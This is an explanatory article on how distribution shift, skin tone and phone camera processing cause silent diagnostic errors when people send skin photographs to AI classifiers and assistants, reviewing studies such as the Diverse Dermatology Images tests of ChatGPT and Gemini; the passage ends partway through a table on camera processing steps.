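# Consumer-uploaded medical images: distribution shift and silent failure in multimodal AI models

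## Consumer skin photographs, distribution shift and silent failure

Many people now photograph a rash or a mole with a phone and ask an AI system what it is, using either a skin app or a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Their photos may differ from the images the model was trained on in lighting, camera, skin colour or the disease shown. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use *distribution shift*, and it makes wrong answers more likely. A *silent failure* is a wrong answer that comes with high confidence, or with no sign of doubt, so neither the user nor the system gets a warning.

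### One photograph, from lamp to answer

Suppose a man notices that a mole on his forearm looks darker than he remembers. He takes one close-up picture of it under a yellow bedside lamp and sends it to an AI assistant, asking whether he should worry.

A close-up photograph of a suspicious mole, taken in a dim room under a warm bulb, is poor from the start. The bulb gives off little blue light, so the sensor records little about the blue and grey tones a dermatologist would look for. In dim light, the camera needs either a longer exposure, which blurs the image, or stronger amplification of the signal, which adds speckle. The lens may not focus at all so close to the skin. The photograph also doesn't show how large the mole is, whether it stands out from others on the same arm, or what it looked like months earlier.

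Then the phone processes the image. Each point on a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue, and software fills in the other two colours from neighbouring points. The software also estimates the colour of the lamp and adjusts the image's colours to compensate, which is hard to do well when skin fills the frame and nothing white is in view. Noise reduction smooths away the speckle and some of the fine lines of pigment. Sharpening can make the mole's border look sharper than it is. Saving the file as a JPEG discards more fine detail and usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness.

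Uploading can remove more detail, because many services shrink and recompress images. If a service reduces a photo from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000, a mole that spanned 200 pixels now spans 50. The assistant's vision encoder then turns the resulting image into numbers, and the language model writes its reply from those numbers and the typed question.

When one step loses information about the lesion, later steps cannot recover it by processing the picture further. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. The model can fill the gap with what is usual for moles, and its guess will read as fluently as an observation. New information has to come from another source, such as a second photo in daylight or a typed remark that the mole has grown.

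### How many people ask

The late hour in that example is realistic. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026. Nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms, test results or conditions, or those of someone close to them. Questions about symptoms rose in the evening and at night, when phones overtake desktop computers and most clinics are shut. One in seven of the conversations about symptoms or conditions was on behalf of another person, often a child or a parent, so the user may not know the patient's full history. The data cover skin only briefly, with advice on skin and hair making up 7.3% of the conversations about existing conditions and their care.

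In June 2026, 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one health purpose, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In the same survey, 51% of adults used chatbots for any purpose (Pew Research Center, 2026), so about half of all chatbot users bring symptoms to them. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of adults turned to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

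OpenAI's counts are global and much broader, covering questions about diet and exercise as well as symptoms. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number of people who bring health questions to ChatGPT at more than 300 million a week, up from 230 million in January (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). The January announcement invited users to upload photos and described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

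The number of these people who send a picture of their skin is unknown. The closest figure is from an earlier KFF poll (2026), conducted in February and March, in which 41% of those who had used AI for health in the past year, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information. But the question listed test results and doctors' notes as examples and did not count photographs separately. Taking such pictures is common, though, among people with a skin disease. In *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis*, a survey of 100 patients with eczema, 71 had photographed their own lesions with a phone.

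### Classifiers, assistants and how to score them

A skin app usually contains a *classifier*, a model that scores each label on a fixed list and assigns the image to one of them. In the common design, the scores must add up to 100%. If the list holds seven kinds of mole and growth, the classifier will still divide 100% among those seven when given a photo of shingles or a carpet, unless the designers have added a way to reject images.

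A *multimodal assistant* is a general conversational model that accepts images as well as text and answers in free text. It isn't limited to a fixed list of diagnoses, so it can name shingles. It can also use what the user types, ask a question back, or request a better picture. But it normally shows no confidence score, so the reader has to judge its confidence from its wording. It also takes more work to test, because someone must decide whether an answer like "probably a harmless age spot, but keep an eye on it" counts as right.

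Three measures recur in tests of both. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a system correctly flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears. Lowering the threshold, the score at which an app flags a case, raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The *AUC* (area under the curve) covers all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random harmless one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. A high AUC therefore shows that a model ranks lesions well, but not whether the app's maker chose a sensible threshold.

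The type of image matters as much as the measure. A *dermoscopic image* is a magnified picture taken through a dermatoscope, a lens with controlled light that shows structures below the skin's surface. A *clinical photograph* is an ordinary camera picture. The man with the lamp took a poor clinical photograph, so a model's score on dermoscopic images is weak evidence of how it will perform on his picture.

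### What shifts

Let x be an image and y its true diagnosis. P(x) describes which images appear and how often, P(y) is how common each diagnosis is among them, and P(y|x) is the probability of each diagnosis given a particular image. A classifier learns to approximate P(y|x) from its training images. Distribution shift means that at least one of P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) differs between training and use.

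*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of shift and presents dermoscopic examples that the researchers built for each. The first, *corruption shift*, is damage to the image itself. The researchers brightened, blurred, warped and added noise to pictures of lesions. The yellow lamp is another example of this shift. Such damage changes how images look, P(x), and can also change which diagnosis a given appearance implies, P(y|x). When the researchers brightened an image of a malignant lesion, the lesion took on the paler, smoother look of a benign one, and the classifier failed silently. An appearance that had indicated a benign lesion in training could now come from a malignant one too.

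*Acquisition shift* occurs when images come from a different place, device or routine for taking pictures. Bungert and colleagues trained a classifier on images from several sources and held out those from one hospital, either Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York or the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. Some malignant lesions in the New York images were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training set, and the classifier labelled them benign, again without a warning. Both hospitals used dermatoscopes, so the shift to phone photographs taken at home is surely larger than the shift between hospitals.

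A new setting also brings new people, whose skin tones may be rare in the training data. Studies describe skin tone mostly with two scales. The *Fitzpatrick skin type* grades how readily skin burns or tans in the sun, from I to VI. Dermatologists devised it to set doses of ultraviolet treatment, and it is only a proxy for colour. The *Monk scale*, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, is a set of ten colour swatches matched to the skin by eye. Coverage of skin tones matters in practice because White adults in the Pew survey were less likely to use chatbots for health (29%) than Black (35%), Hispanic (39%) or Asian adults (56%, English speakers only).

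In *manifestation shift*, a disease appears in a form that was missing from the training data. To simulate this, Bungert and colleagues withheld two subtypes of lesion from training. One was harmless keratosis-like growths, and the other was actinic keratoses, sun-damaged patches that their data grouped with the malignant lesions. Many of the harmless growths were rough and irregular, much like the malignant lesions in the training data, and the classifier made confident mistakes on them. The same problem arises in a consumer app whenever someone photographs a condition that was left out of its training data.

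*Prevalence shift* is a change in P(y), meaning that each disease looks as it did in training but is more or less common. It is easy to overlook because no single picture looks wrong. Suppose a hypothetical classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. In a specialist collection of 1,000 lesions, including 300 melanomas, it flags 270 melanomas and 140 harmless lesions, so about two in three flags are correct. In a set of 10,000 moles photographed by worried phone owners, including 10 melanomas, it flags 9 melanomas and 1,998 harmless moles. Only about one in 220 flags is now correct, although sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

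The scores go wrong in the same way. Bayes' rule gives the correction, as long as each disease looks the same in both settings:

odds in use = odds in training × (prior odds in use ÷ prior odds in training)

Prior odds are the odds of melanoma before anyone looks at the picture. They are 300 to 700 in the collection and 10 to 9,990 among the phone owners. A melanoma score of 90%, perfectly accurate in the collection, means odds of 9 to 1. Adjusting for the phone owners' prior odds reduces this to about 0.02 to 1, a probability of 2%. An app that still displays "90%" greatly overstates the risk, and a better camera would not fix the error.

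Melanoma is probably less common among real users than among clinic patients. Pew Research Center found that 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over, and melanoma is mostly a disease of later life. Conversely, a model trained where a tropical skin infection is rare will underestimate its likelihood where the infection is common, giving users false reassurance instead of false alarms.

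### When a failure is silent

A mistake does less harm if something flags it. For example, the app might show a low confidence score, or the assistant might write that the picture is too dark to judge. Bungert and colleagues define a silent failure as a case where the classifier gets the diagnosis wrong and the confidence score fails to catch the error. In one of their examples, a classifier misjudged an image from an unfamiliar hospital, and the researchers computed its confidence in that prediction by two methods. One method gave a low score, so the system could have passed the case to a doctor, but the other gave a high score, which made the failure silent.

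In symbols:

P(silent failure) = P(wrong) × P(no warning | wrong)

Shift can push up both factors, and they multiply. Say a system errs on 20% of good photographs and its warning catches three errors in four; 5% of its answers are then silent failures. If bad lighting doubles the error rate to 40%, and the warning now catches only half of the errors, the share is 20%. Errors have doubled and silent failures have quadrupled. (The numbers are invented, but the worry behind them is not: none of the confidence scores that Bungert and colleagues benchmarked prevented silent failures reliably.)

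Silent failure can also occur without distribution shift. The same researchers found confident mistakes on images drawn from the same sources as the training data, where a malignant lesion looked like a typical benign one. Perfectly calibrated confidence scores would not remove the problem either. A model that is right in 95% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence is still wrong in the other 5%, and those errors have the same high score as the correct answers.

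An assistant's warning is anything in its reply that would lead a sensible reader to doubt the answer, such as a hedge, a request for another photo, or advice to see a doctor about this particular lesion. A standard line about consulting a professional does not count, because it is attached to every answer and so cannot help the reader tell correct answers from wrong ones.

*As AI Adoption Grows, Dermatologists Navigate Patient Misinformation* (Dermatology Times, 2026) describes a case of this sort, in which a patient brought the dermatologist Roman Bronfenbrenner a printout from Gemini (the article does not give the version). It identified an itchy rash as eczema and recommended steroid cream. The rash was shingles, a viral infection, and the patient left with an antiviral drug. Bronfenbrenner attributed the error partly to the patient having supplied only close-up photographs and the word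 "itchy". Shingles typically runs in a band along one side of the body, which a close-up can easily crop out. He mentions no hedge in the printout. He also thinks that current assistants often admit doubt and send people to a doctor, though one anecdote cannot show how often they do.

Silent failures can also frighten people for no reason. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), the dentist Andrew Elnazir says that patients now arrive worried about extensive dental work because a chatbot commented on a photo of their teeth, even though a supposed cavity may be a stain. A dentist can correct this error during the visit. False reassurance is harder to correct because it leaves people with no reason to visit. People who say that AI advice kept them from treatment have begun to sue.

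If the system gives no warning, the user has to notice the error. Among people who use AI for health at least monthly, 69% told KFF they were confident they could tell true health information from false in a chatbot's answers. That confidence is hard to justify for a photograph, because someone who could recognise a wrong answer would probably not have needed to ask. A clinician could catch an error the user misses, if the user goes to one. In the KFF poll from early 2026, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

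## Errors across skin tones

Skin classifiers have mostly made more mistakes on dark skin than on light skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a December 2025 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on Fitzpatrick types I to III than on types IV to VI. The cause is harder to establish because, in most image collections, people with dark skin also have different diseases from people with light skin, so a model may do worse on their pictures for reasons unrelated to skin colour. Whether general assistants show the same gap is disputed, since two 2026 tests of GPT-5.2 reached opposite results.

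### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

Much of the later work relies on the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a diagnosis based on examining the tissue. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled it by searching ten years of biopsy records from Stanford's clinics. No earlier public test set had biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. Clinic staff took the pictures from about six inches away, usually with a smartphone, so these are clinical photographs like a user's own, though taken by people with practice.

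The collection has 208 images of Fitzpatrick types I–II (49 of them malignant), 241 of types III–IV (74 malignant) and 207 of types V–VI (48 malignant). To build the type I–II group, the researchers took each lesion on type V or VI skin and looked for one on type I or II skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, from the same three-year period. They did not match types III–IV, so the fairest comparison is between types I–II and types V–VI.

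Three classifiers then labeled each image benign or malignant. ModelDerm was available through a public interface. DeepDerm was the researchers' own version of a well-known 2017 classifier. HAM 10000 is named after its training set, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images.

| | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM 10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC in its original test | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| AUC on all of DDI | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
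| AUC, types I–II | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| AUC, types V–VI | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity, types I–II | 41% | 69% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, types V–VI | 12% | 23% | 6% |
| Specificity, types I–II | 75% | 38% | 99% |
| Specificity, types V–VI | 89% | 68% | 99% |

All three models did far worse on DDI than in their original tests, and most of the drop was unrelated to dark skin. Their AUC fell by 0.20 to 0.30 on the lightest skin and was a further 0.09 to 0.15 lower on dark skin. One likely reason for the general drop is that doctors only biopsy lesions that look doubtful, so DDI contains few of the obviously harmless moles that make a test easy. The HAM 10000 model was also trained on dermoscopic images but tested on ordinary photographs.

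Two of the three classifiers missed more cancers on dark skin than on light skin. ModelDerm caught 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin, and DeepDerm caught 69% and 23%. Their specificity was higher on dark skin, so both were more likely to call a lesion there benign, whether or not it was. On dark skin, DeepDerm flagged 23% of the cancers and 32% of the benign lesions, so a flag was no evidence of cancer. For users with dark skin, an app built on such a model would mostly fail by giving false reassurance. HAM 10000 had the best AUC of the three but called nearly every lesion benign on all skin types, because the threshold that had caught 68% of cancers in its original test did not work on these photographs.

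Dermatologists had trouble with the same pictures. Three of them, with 5, 9 and 27 years of experience, judged each photograph without patient history, and the researchers took the majority vote. Their AUC was 0.75 on light skin and 0.62 on dark skin. The paper reports their sensitivity inconsistently, as 72% on light skin and 59% on dark skin in the main text, but 84% and 40% in the supplement. Because each group has fewer than 50 cancers, the p-value in the main text, about 9 in a million, fits only the supplement's figures. If the supplement is correct, the dermatologists missed about 60% of the cancers on dark skin. This is little evidence of how they perform in a clinic, where they can touch the lesion and ask questions, but many classifiers are trained on labels that dermatologists assigned from a photograph alone.

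The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on 60% of the DDI images and tested them on a held-out 20%, repeating the procedure with 20 random splits. Fine-tuning closed the gap between skin tones. DeepDerm reached an AUC of 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000 reached 0.74 and 0.77. Both models now did better than the three dermatologists on dark skin.

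Three training methods meant to even out performance between groups failed to do so with DeepDerm's original data, leaving its AUC on dark skin between 0.45 and 0.50. This wasn't a very strong test of the methods, because the original data had no skin-type labels and the researchers had to balance the images by source, hoping that skin tone varied with it.

Fine-tuning fixed the models' performance on held-out pictures from the same clinics, but this doesn't show whether the fix would hold for photographs that people take at home. The 656 images also come from 570 patients, so some patients may have had one picture in the training set and another in the test set, which would make the fix look more effective than it is.

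### Skin tone or rare cancers?

The matching in DDI was approximate. When the researchers could not find the same diagnosis on light skin, they accepted a similar one, such as another type of non-melanoma skin cancer. As a result, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin are common types (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma), compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The uncommon cancers include Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin that can resemble eczema. A classifier trained mostly on common cancers would do worse on the dark-skin group even if skin colour did not affect its accuracy.

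Daneshjou and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on common diseases only. The gap in AUC disappeared for ModelDerm (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark) and for the dermatologists (0.80 and 0.81), but remained for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and HAM 10000 (0.75 and 0.62). Sensitivity still differed. The dermatologists detected 93% of the common cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin, and DeepDerm detected 71% and 31%. But the dark-skin percentages are now based on 16 cancers, so each cancer changes them by about six points.

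Rare disease therefore explains much of the gap, and perhaps all of it for ModelDerm. ModelDerm was trained on white and Asian patients, and the other two models mainly on white patients, so its broader training data may explain why it did better. This explanation is tentative because there are only three models and they differ in many other ways.

The researchers acknowledge that other confounders could exist. Their fine-tuning experiment shows that diverse data can close the gap, but the new data contained rare cancers as well as dark skin, so the result can't establish which of the two the models had been missing.

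Other explanations look weaker. Dermatologists rated the photographs of light and dark skin as similar in quality. Rulers and pen marks cannot account for DeepDerm's gap, because it did worse when they were present and they were less common in the dark-skin pictures. An earlier workshop version, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), notes that DeepDerm's training data already included images from Stanford, so a change of hospital is an unlikely cause of its drop. That argument doesn't apply to the other two models, and since all of DDI comes from a single centre, the dataset can't be used to check whether the gap would be the same elsewhere.

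### Few dark-skin photographs to learn from

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) had annotators assign a Fitzpatrick skin type to 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases. The resulting collection of training images, Fitzpatrick17k, is unbalanced, with 7,755 images of types I–II and 2,168 of types V–VI. For 25 of the 114 conditions, it has no images of type VI skin. Types V and VI make up about 9% of the malignant images, or roughly 210 pictures across all cancers.

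Training reduces a classifier's average error over all its images. If 13% of the images show dark skin, a visual cue that works only on light skin still lowers the average a great deal, so training puts little pressure on the classifier to replace it with one that works on all skin tones.

Groh and colleagues trained a model on one band of skin types and tested it on the others. The model had to pick one of 114 conditions, so random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. After training on types I–II, it was right on 15.9% of type III images, 14.2% of type IV, 10.1% of type V and 9.0% of type VI. After training on types V–VI, the pattern reversed, and accuracy fell from 12.9% on type IV to 4.4% on type I. Accuracy seems to depend on how closely the test images resemble the training images, not on dark skin being inherently harder to classify, although the diseases also differ between bands.

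However, this pattern disappeared when they trained on all skin types together. On a random test sample, the model was right on 28.9% of type V images and only 15.8% of type I images, despite having trained on far more of the latter. This could have been an artefact of the messy data. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found many near-identical pictures in the collection, which meant a model could be tested on images almost identical to those it trained on. When they removed the duplicates and repeated the experiments, the model trained on all types was still more accurate on type V (32.1%) and type VI (26.0%) than on type I (21.7%). Accuracy also still fell with distance from the training types when the model trained only on types I–II, from 17.2% on type III to 9.3% on type VI.

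Both patterns are probably real. Having few images of dark skin in training doesn't guarantee a lower score on dark skin, because the score also depends on which diseases those images show and how hard the diseases are to tell apart. Average accuracy over 114 conditions can be high even when accuracy is low for one of them, such as melanoma on the sole of the foot.

Even the diagnoses in Fitzpatrick17k are uncertain. A dermatologist who checked 504 images for Groh and colleagues judged 3.4% of them mislabelled. *CleanPatrick* (2025), which relied on medical crowd workers, estimates the label error rate at 32%. The true rate matters when comparing accuracy across skin types, because label errors lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect model.

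### Redness that does not look red

Disease can also look different on dark skin. This is another manifestation shift, and more pictures alone would not fix it. Inflamed skin is red because widened blood vessels carry more blood near the surface, but in dark skin, melanin absorbs much of the light that would show this colour. According to *CAMEO* (2026), a proposal for fairer skin diagnosis, the redness (*erythema*) often looks purple, brown or grey on skin types V and VI. Doctors miss inflammatory diseases such as eczema more often on darker skin, or score them as milder. A model that has learned "red and scaly" from light skin has the same difficulty.

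People also label the training images, and they look at the same faint redness. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, followed this from the labels into a model. They used SkinCon, a set of 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick17k in which dermatologists' labels record visible signs such as erythema, scale or dark patches. After removing duplicates they had 1,176 images of light skin (types I–II) and 242 of dark skin (types V–VI). For each sign they estimated an odds ratio within the same disease:

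odds ratio = odds of the label on dark skin ÷ odds of the label on light skin

Comparing eczema only with eczema, and psoriasis only with psoriasis, prevents differences in the mix of diseases from producing the result. The odds ratio for erythema was 0.17 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.23). If annotators marked erythema in half of the light-skin images of a disease, this ratio would mean they marked it in about 15% of the dark-skin images. They marked darkened and lightened patches more often on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Papules (small bumps) and scale, which annotators can recognise without relying on colour, showed no clear difference.

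Li and colleagues then trained a model to predict the signs from the picture and applied it to images outside its training set. The odds ratio for erythema in its predictions was 0.25. When they converted its probabilities into yes-or-no answers, the ratio was 0.17, the same as in the labels. The model never received anyone's skin type, so it must have learned the pattern from the images, possibly from skin colour itself.

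This makes the error hard to find. A common way to look for wrong labels is to flag those that differ from a trained model's predictions. If the model has learned to miss redness on dark skin, its predictions will match the labels of annotators who missed it too. Li and colleagues tested three detectors on images that SkinCon marks as free of erythema. The task was to find those where a separate caption, checked by dermatologists, mentions redness. The detectors' AUCs were 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65, below the 0.72 of a baseline that ignored the image and used only how often each disease carries the erythema label. One detector also flagged erythema labels as wrong three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, so an auditor who removed the flagged labels would have deleted more of the few that dark-skin images had.

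The study shows that annotators label dark and light skin differently, but it does not show that every difference is an error. The researchers think the extra labels for dark patches may be partly correct, since inflammation leaves such patches more often on darker skin. For erythema, the most plausible explanation is that annotators missed redness on darker skin. The researchers tried to confirm this with the captions, but only 109 images were usable and the interval was too wide to support a conclusion. The dermatologists behind the captions had also worked from the photographs, so they may have missed the same redness.

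### ChatGPT and Gemini on the DDI photographs

A general assistant trains on a far broader range of pictures than a skin classifier, so it may not have the same gaps. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 656 DDI images in February and March 2026, using the ordinary browser versions. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The prompt asked for the three most likely diagnoses in order. Each image was submitted to each assistant four times, once without a skin type, once with the correct type and twice with a wrong one, for a total of 5,248 answers.

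An answer scored 3 points if the biopsy diagnosis came first in the list, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if it was missing. Without a skin type in the prompt, ChatGPT put the right diagnosis first for 23.0% of the images and somewhere in its list for 45.4%. Gemini managed 31.6% and 53.5%. The average scores by skin type were:

| | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2, malignant | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
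| Gemini 3.1 Pro, malignant | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |
| ChatGPT 5.2, benign | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, benign | 0.99 | 1.54 | 0.96 |

For cancers, scores fall steeply on dark skin, and Gemini's lead over ChatGPT disappears. For benign lesions, neither assistant's scores differed significantly between the lightest and darkest skin. This is roughly what one would expect if rare cancers caused much of the drop. Two thirds of the cancers on dark skin are uncommon, whereas the benign lesions in DDI are mostly common conditions on both light skin (148 of 159) and dark skin (140 of 159). If skin colour were the main obstacle, it should also make benign growths harder to name. This isn't conclusive, because recognising some cancers may depend on colour in ways that recognising benign growths does not, and the study did not report scores for common cancers alone.

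Both assistants suggested cancer as a possible diagnosis for most harmless lesions. Bhagwat and colleagues counted an answer as an alarm if any of its three diagnoses was malignant. ChatGPT had a sensitivity of 67.3% and a specificity of 42.5%, and Gemini had 81.3% and 22.9%. About 26% of all the lesions were malignant, compared with 29% of those that triggered an alarm from ChatGPT and 27% from Gemini, so an alarm barely raised the probability of cancer. The counting rule is harsh, since a careful doctor might also list melanoma third for a doubtful mole, and a user who reads "probably a wart" first may not be frightened by the third diagnosis. Still, listing cancer this often gives users little help in deciding whether to see a doctor.

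The assistants also missed cancers. ChatGPT's list omitted the confirmed cancer for 86 of the 171 malignant images, and Gemini's omitted it for 55, though some of those lists named a different cancer.

Stating the correct skin type did not improve accuracy significantly. Stating a badly wrong one, such as type V–VI for a patient with type I–II skin, may have reduced ChatGPT's accuracy. Among the 97 cancers on the lightest and darkest skin, ChatGPT left out the right diagnosis 55 times with no skin type in the prompt and 63 times with the opposite type. Ten answers lost the right diagnosis and two gained it. Gemini's count hardly changed, from 42 to 43. The ChatGPT result is fragile (p = 0.043 in an exploratory analysis), and since the researchers asked each question only once, they could not measure how often answers to the same prompt vary.

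Other changes to a prompt can also affect how performance differs between skin tones. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025), who asked commercial assistants to classify lesions as malignant or benign. When they added example images to the prompt, performance improved on darker skin and got worse on lighter skin. A gap measured with one prompt may therefore differ from the gap users get with another.

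Neither assistant refused any of the 5,248 requests, even though most first-choice diagnoses were wrong. The prompt encouraged this by assigning the role of a "dermatology diagnostic assistant" and asking for no explanations. The researchers also removed caveats and disclaimers before scoring and did not keep the original responses. So the study shows that the assistants will name three diagnoses for practically any lesion when told to, but it can't show how many errors were silent or whether the assistants hedged less often for one skin type than another.

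### A test that found no decline

Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, got a different result with the same generation of OpenAI model. They used Milk10K, a collection of 5,240 lesions, each with a dermoscopic image and a close-up photograph, and drew 92 lesions from each of five skin-tone classes. When GPT-5.2 was given only the dermoscopic image and asked whether the lesion was malignant, it was right for 63%, 66%, 53%, 41% and 55% of lesions, from class 1 (darkest) to class 5 (lightest). If anything, it did better on the two darkest classes, where it caught about 80% of the cancers, compared with 38% to 48% in the other three. The differences in overall performance were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When it was asked to list three diagnoses, its accuracy ranged from 62% to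 70%, with no trend across skin tones.

The two results are compatible, partly because they come from different kinds of images. Dermoscopy may remove some of the difficulty of photographing dark skin. The close-up photographs in Milk10K did not produce a gap between skin tones either, but GPT-5.2 always received them with the dermoscopic image, so the study did not test ordinary photographs alone.

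The datasets also cover different diseases. Milk10K focuses on skin cancers and the growths that resemble them, while the cancers on dark skin in DDI are mostly rare types that a model may fail to identify on any skin tone.

The question put to the model also matters. In an earlier test on 324 DDI images, Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, found that ChatGPT-4o named melanoma less often on darker skin, but they found no significant gap when it only had to say benign or malignant. (The melanoma result sounds dramatic, with a sensitivity of 100% on types I–II and 43% on types V–VI. The reported intervals imply about five melanomas in the first group and seven in the second.)

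A modest difference in accuracy between light and dark skin could also easily go undetected when groups are small. With 92 lesions in a class, the accuracy measured for that class is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Finally, a model that performs near chance has little accuracy to lose. Half of the 460 lesions were malignant, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 56% of the time. If it had no skill on the worst-served group, its accuracy there would be only about six points below its average. Gemini had much more room to fall in the DDI test, where its score on cancers dropped from 2.10 points to 0.65. An equal score across skin tones is therefore not reassuring on its own, and Frederickson and colleagues treat their result as evidence of relative equity, not of readiness for clinical use.

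Claude Sonnet 4, an older model from Anthropic, is an even clearer case, because its management plans were rated worse for darker skin although its diagnoses were no less accurate. In *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant*, Mijares, Bisch and colleagues (2026) gave it 87 photographs without any patient history. It included the right diagnosis for 24% of types I–II, 21% of types III–IV and 28% of types V–VI, or seven, six and eight pictures out of 29. The researchers then gave it the correct diagnosis and the history and asked for a management plan. Two dermatologists, who did not know which system had written which plan, rated its plans 4.35 out of 5 for the lightest skin and 3.44 for the darkest. Dermflow, a dermatology product that collects a history by asking questions, showed the same decline in its plans. Its diagnoses were right for more than 80% of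 the images in every group, so an evaluation of diagnosis alone would have missed the gap in both systems.

### How reliable is the skin type itself?

All of these comparisons depend on sorting people into groups. The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to sun, which a photograph can't show, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, notes doubts about the scale's validity and repeatability for testing fairness. In Fitzpatrick17k, the annotators matched a dermatologist's label exactly on about a third of 312 reference images and came within one type on about 78%. Abhishek and colleagues examined 1,425 pairs of nearly identical pictures in the same collection and found that 803 pairs had mismatched skin type labels, including one pair labeled type I and type V. Some duplicates differed in whether the camera flash had fired, and lighting can make skin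 look lighter or darker.

Computing the colour directly doesn't solve this. The usual measure is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π

Here L* is the lightness of the skin in the image and b* is its yellowness, and a lower angle means darker skin. *Beyond Fitzpatrick* (Ulrich, Zink and colleagues, 2025) calculated the angle automatically from clinic images of 214 patients. The algorithm chose the right step of the Monk scale for about 90% of the images, but the right Fitzpatrick type for 20% at best. The Monk figure is raised by the many patients with mid-range skin tones, and it drops to about 67% when every step counts equally. The formula also doesn't correct for lighting, so the man with the yellow bedside lamp would measure as darker than he does at noon.

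DDI has better skin tone labels than most collections. Its researchers combined notes from in-person visits with photographs, and the notes conflicted with their own judgement in fewer than 1% of cases. But the labels are Fitzpatrick types, and the public version groups them in pairs. Milk10K uses its own scale, and the two darkest steps contain 111 of its 5,240 lesions. "Dark skin" therefore doesn't refer to quite the same group in the two studies.

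Random labelling errors make a gap look smaller than it is. If a share e of each group really belongs in the other, then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

If one image in five is assigned to the wrong one of two skin-type groups, a true gap of ten percentage points between the groups is measured as six. The effect is strongest for comparisons between neighbouring groups, because few people would confuse type I with type VI. Some findings hold when the labels change. When Li and colleagues repeated their analysis with skin types from a second company's annotators, the odds ratio for erythema was 0.14 instead of 0.17.

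## Errors caused by lighting, focus and phone cameras

Blur, poor exposure and colour casts make skin classifiers less accurate, and a classifier may give different answers for two ordinary photos of the same mole. The most careful experiments date from 2021 and mostly used dermoscopic images. There is less evidence on general assistants. Researchers have tested models from 2024 and 2025 on damaged medical scans, but no published study seems to have tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on photos of the same lesion taken with different phones.

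### How a phone changes colour, border and texture

Doctors judge a pigmented lesion largely by its colours, its border and the fine structure of its surface. Phone makers tune their camera software to produce pleasing pictures, and each processing step can alter at least one of these cues.

| Step | What the phone does | Cue most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Sets the shutter time and amplification from the brightness of the scene | Colour: a dark lesion may come out pale |
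| White balance | Multiplies red, green and blue by different factors to cancel the lamp's colour | Colour: redness, blue and grey tones |
| Noise reduction | Averages neighbouring pixels | Texture: fine pigment lines, light scaling |
| Sharpening | Lightens pixels just outside a dark edge and darkens those just inside | Border: a gradual fade can look like a clean line |
| Tone mapping | Fits the scene's range of brightness into the 256 levels of an ordinary image file | Colour: contrast between lesion and skin |
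| Compression | Drops fine detail and often keeps one colour value for every four pixels | Texture, and colour along the border |

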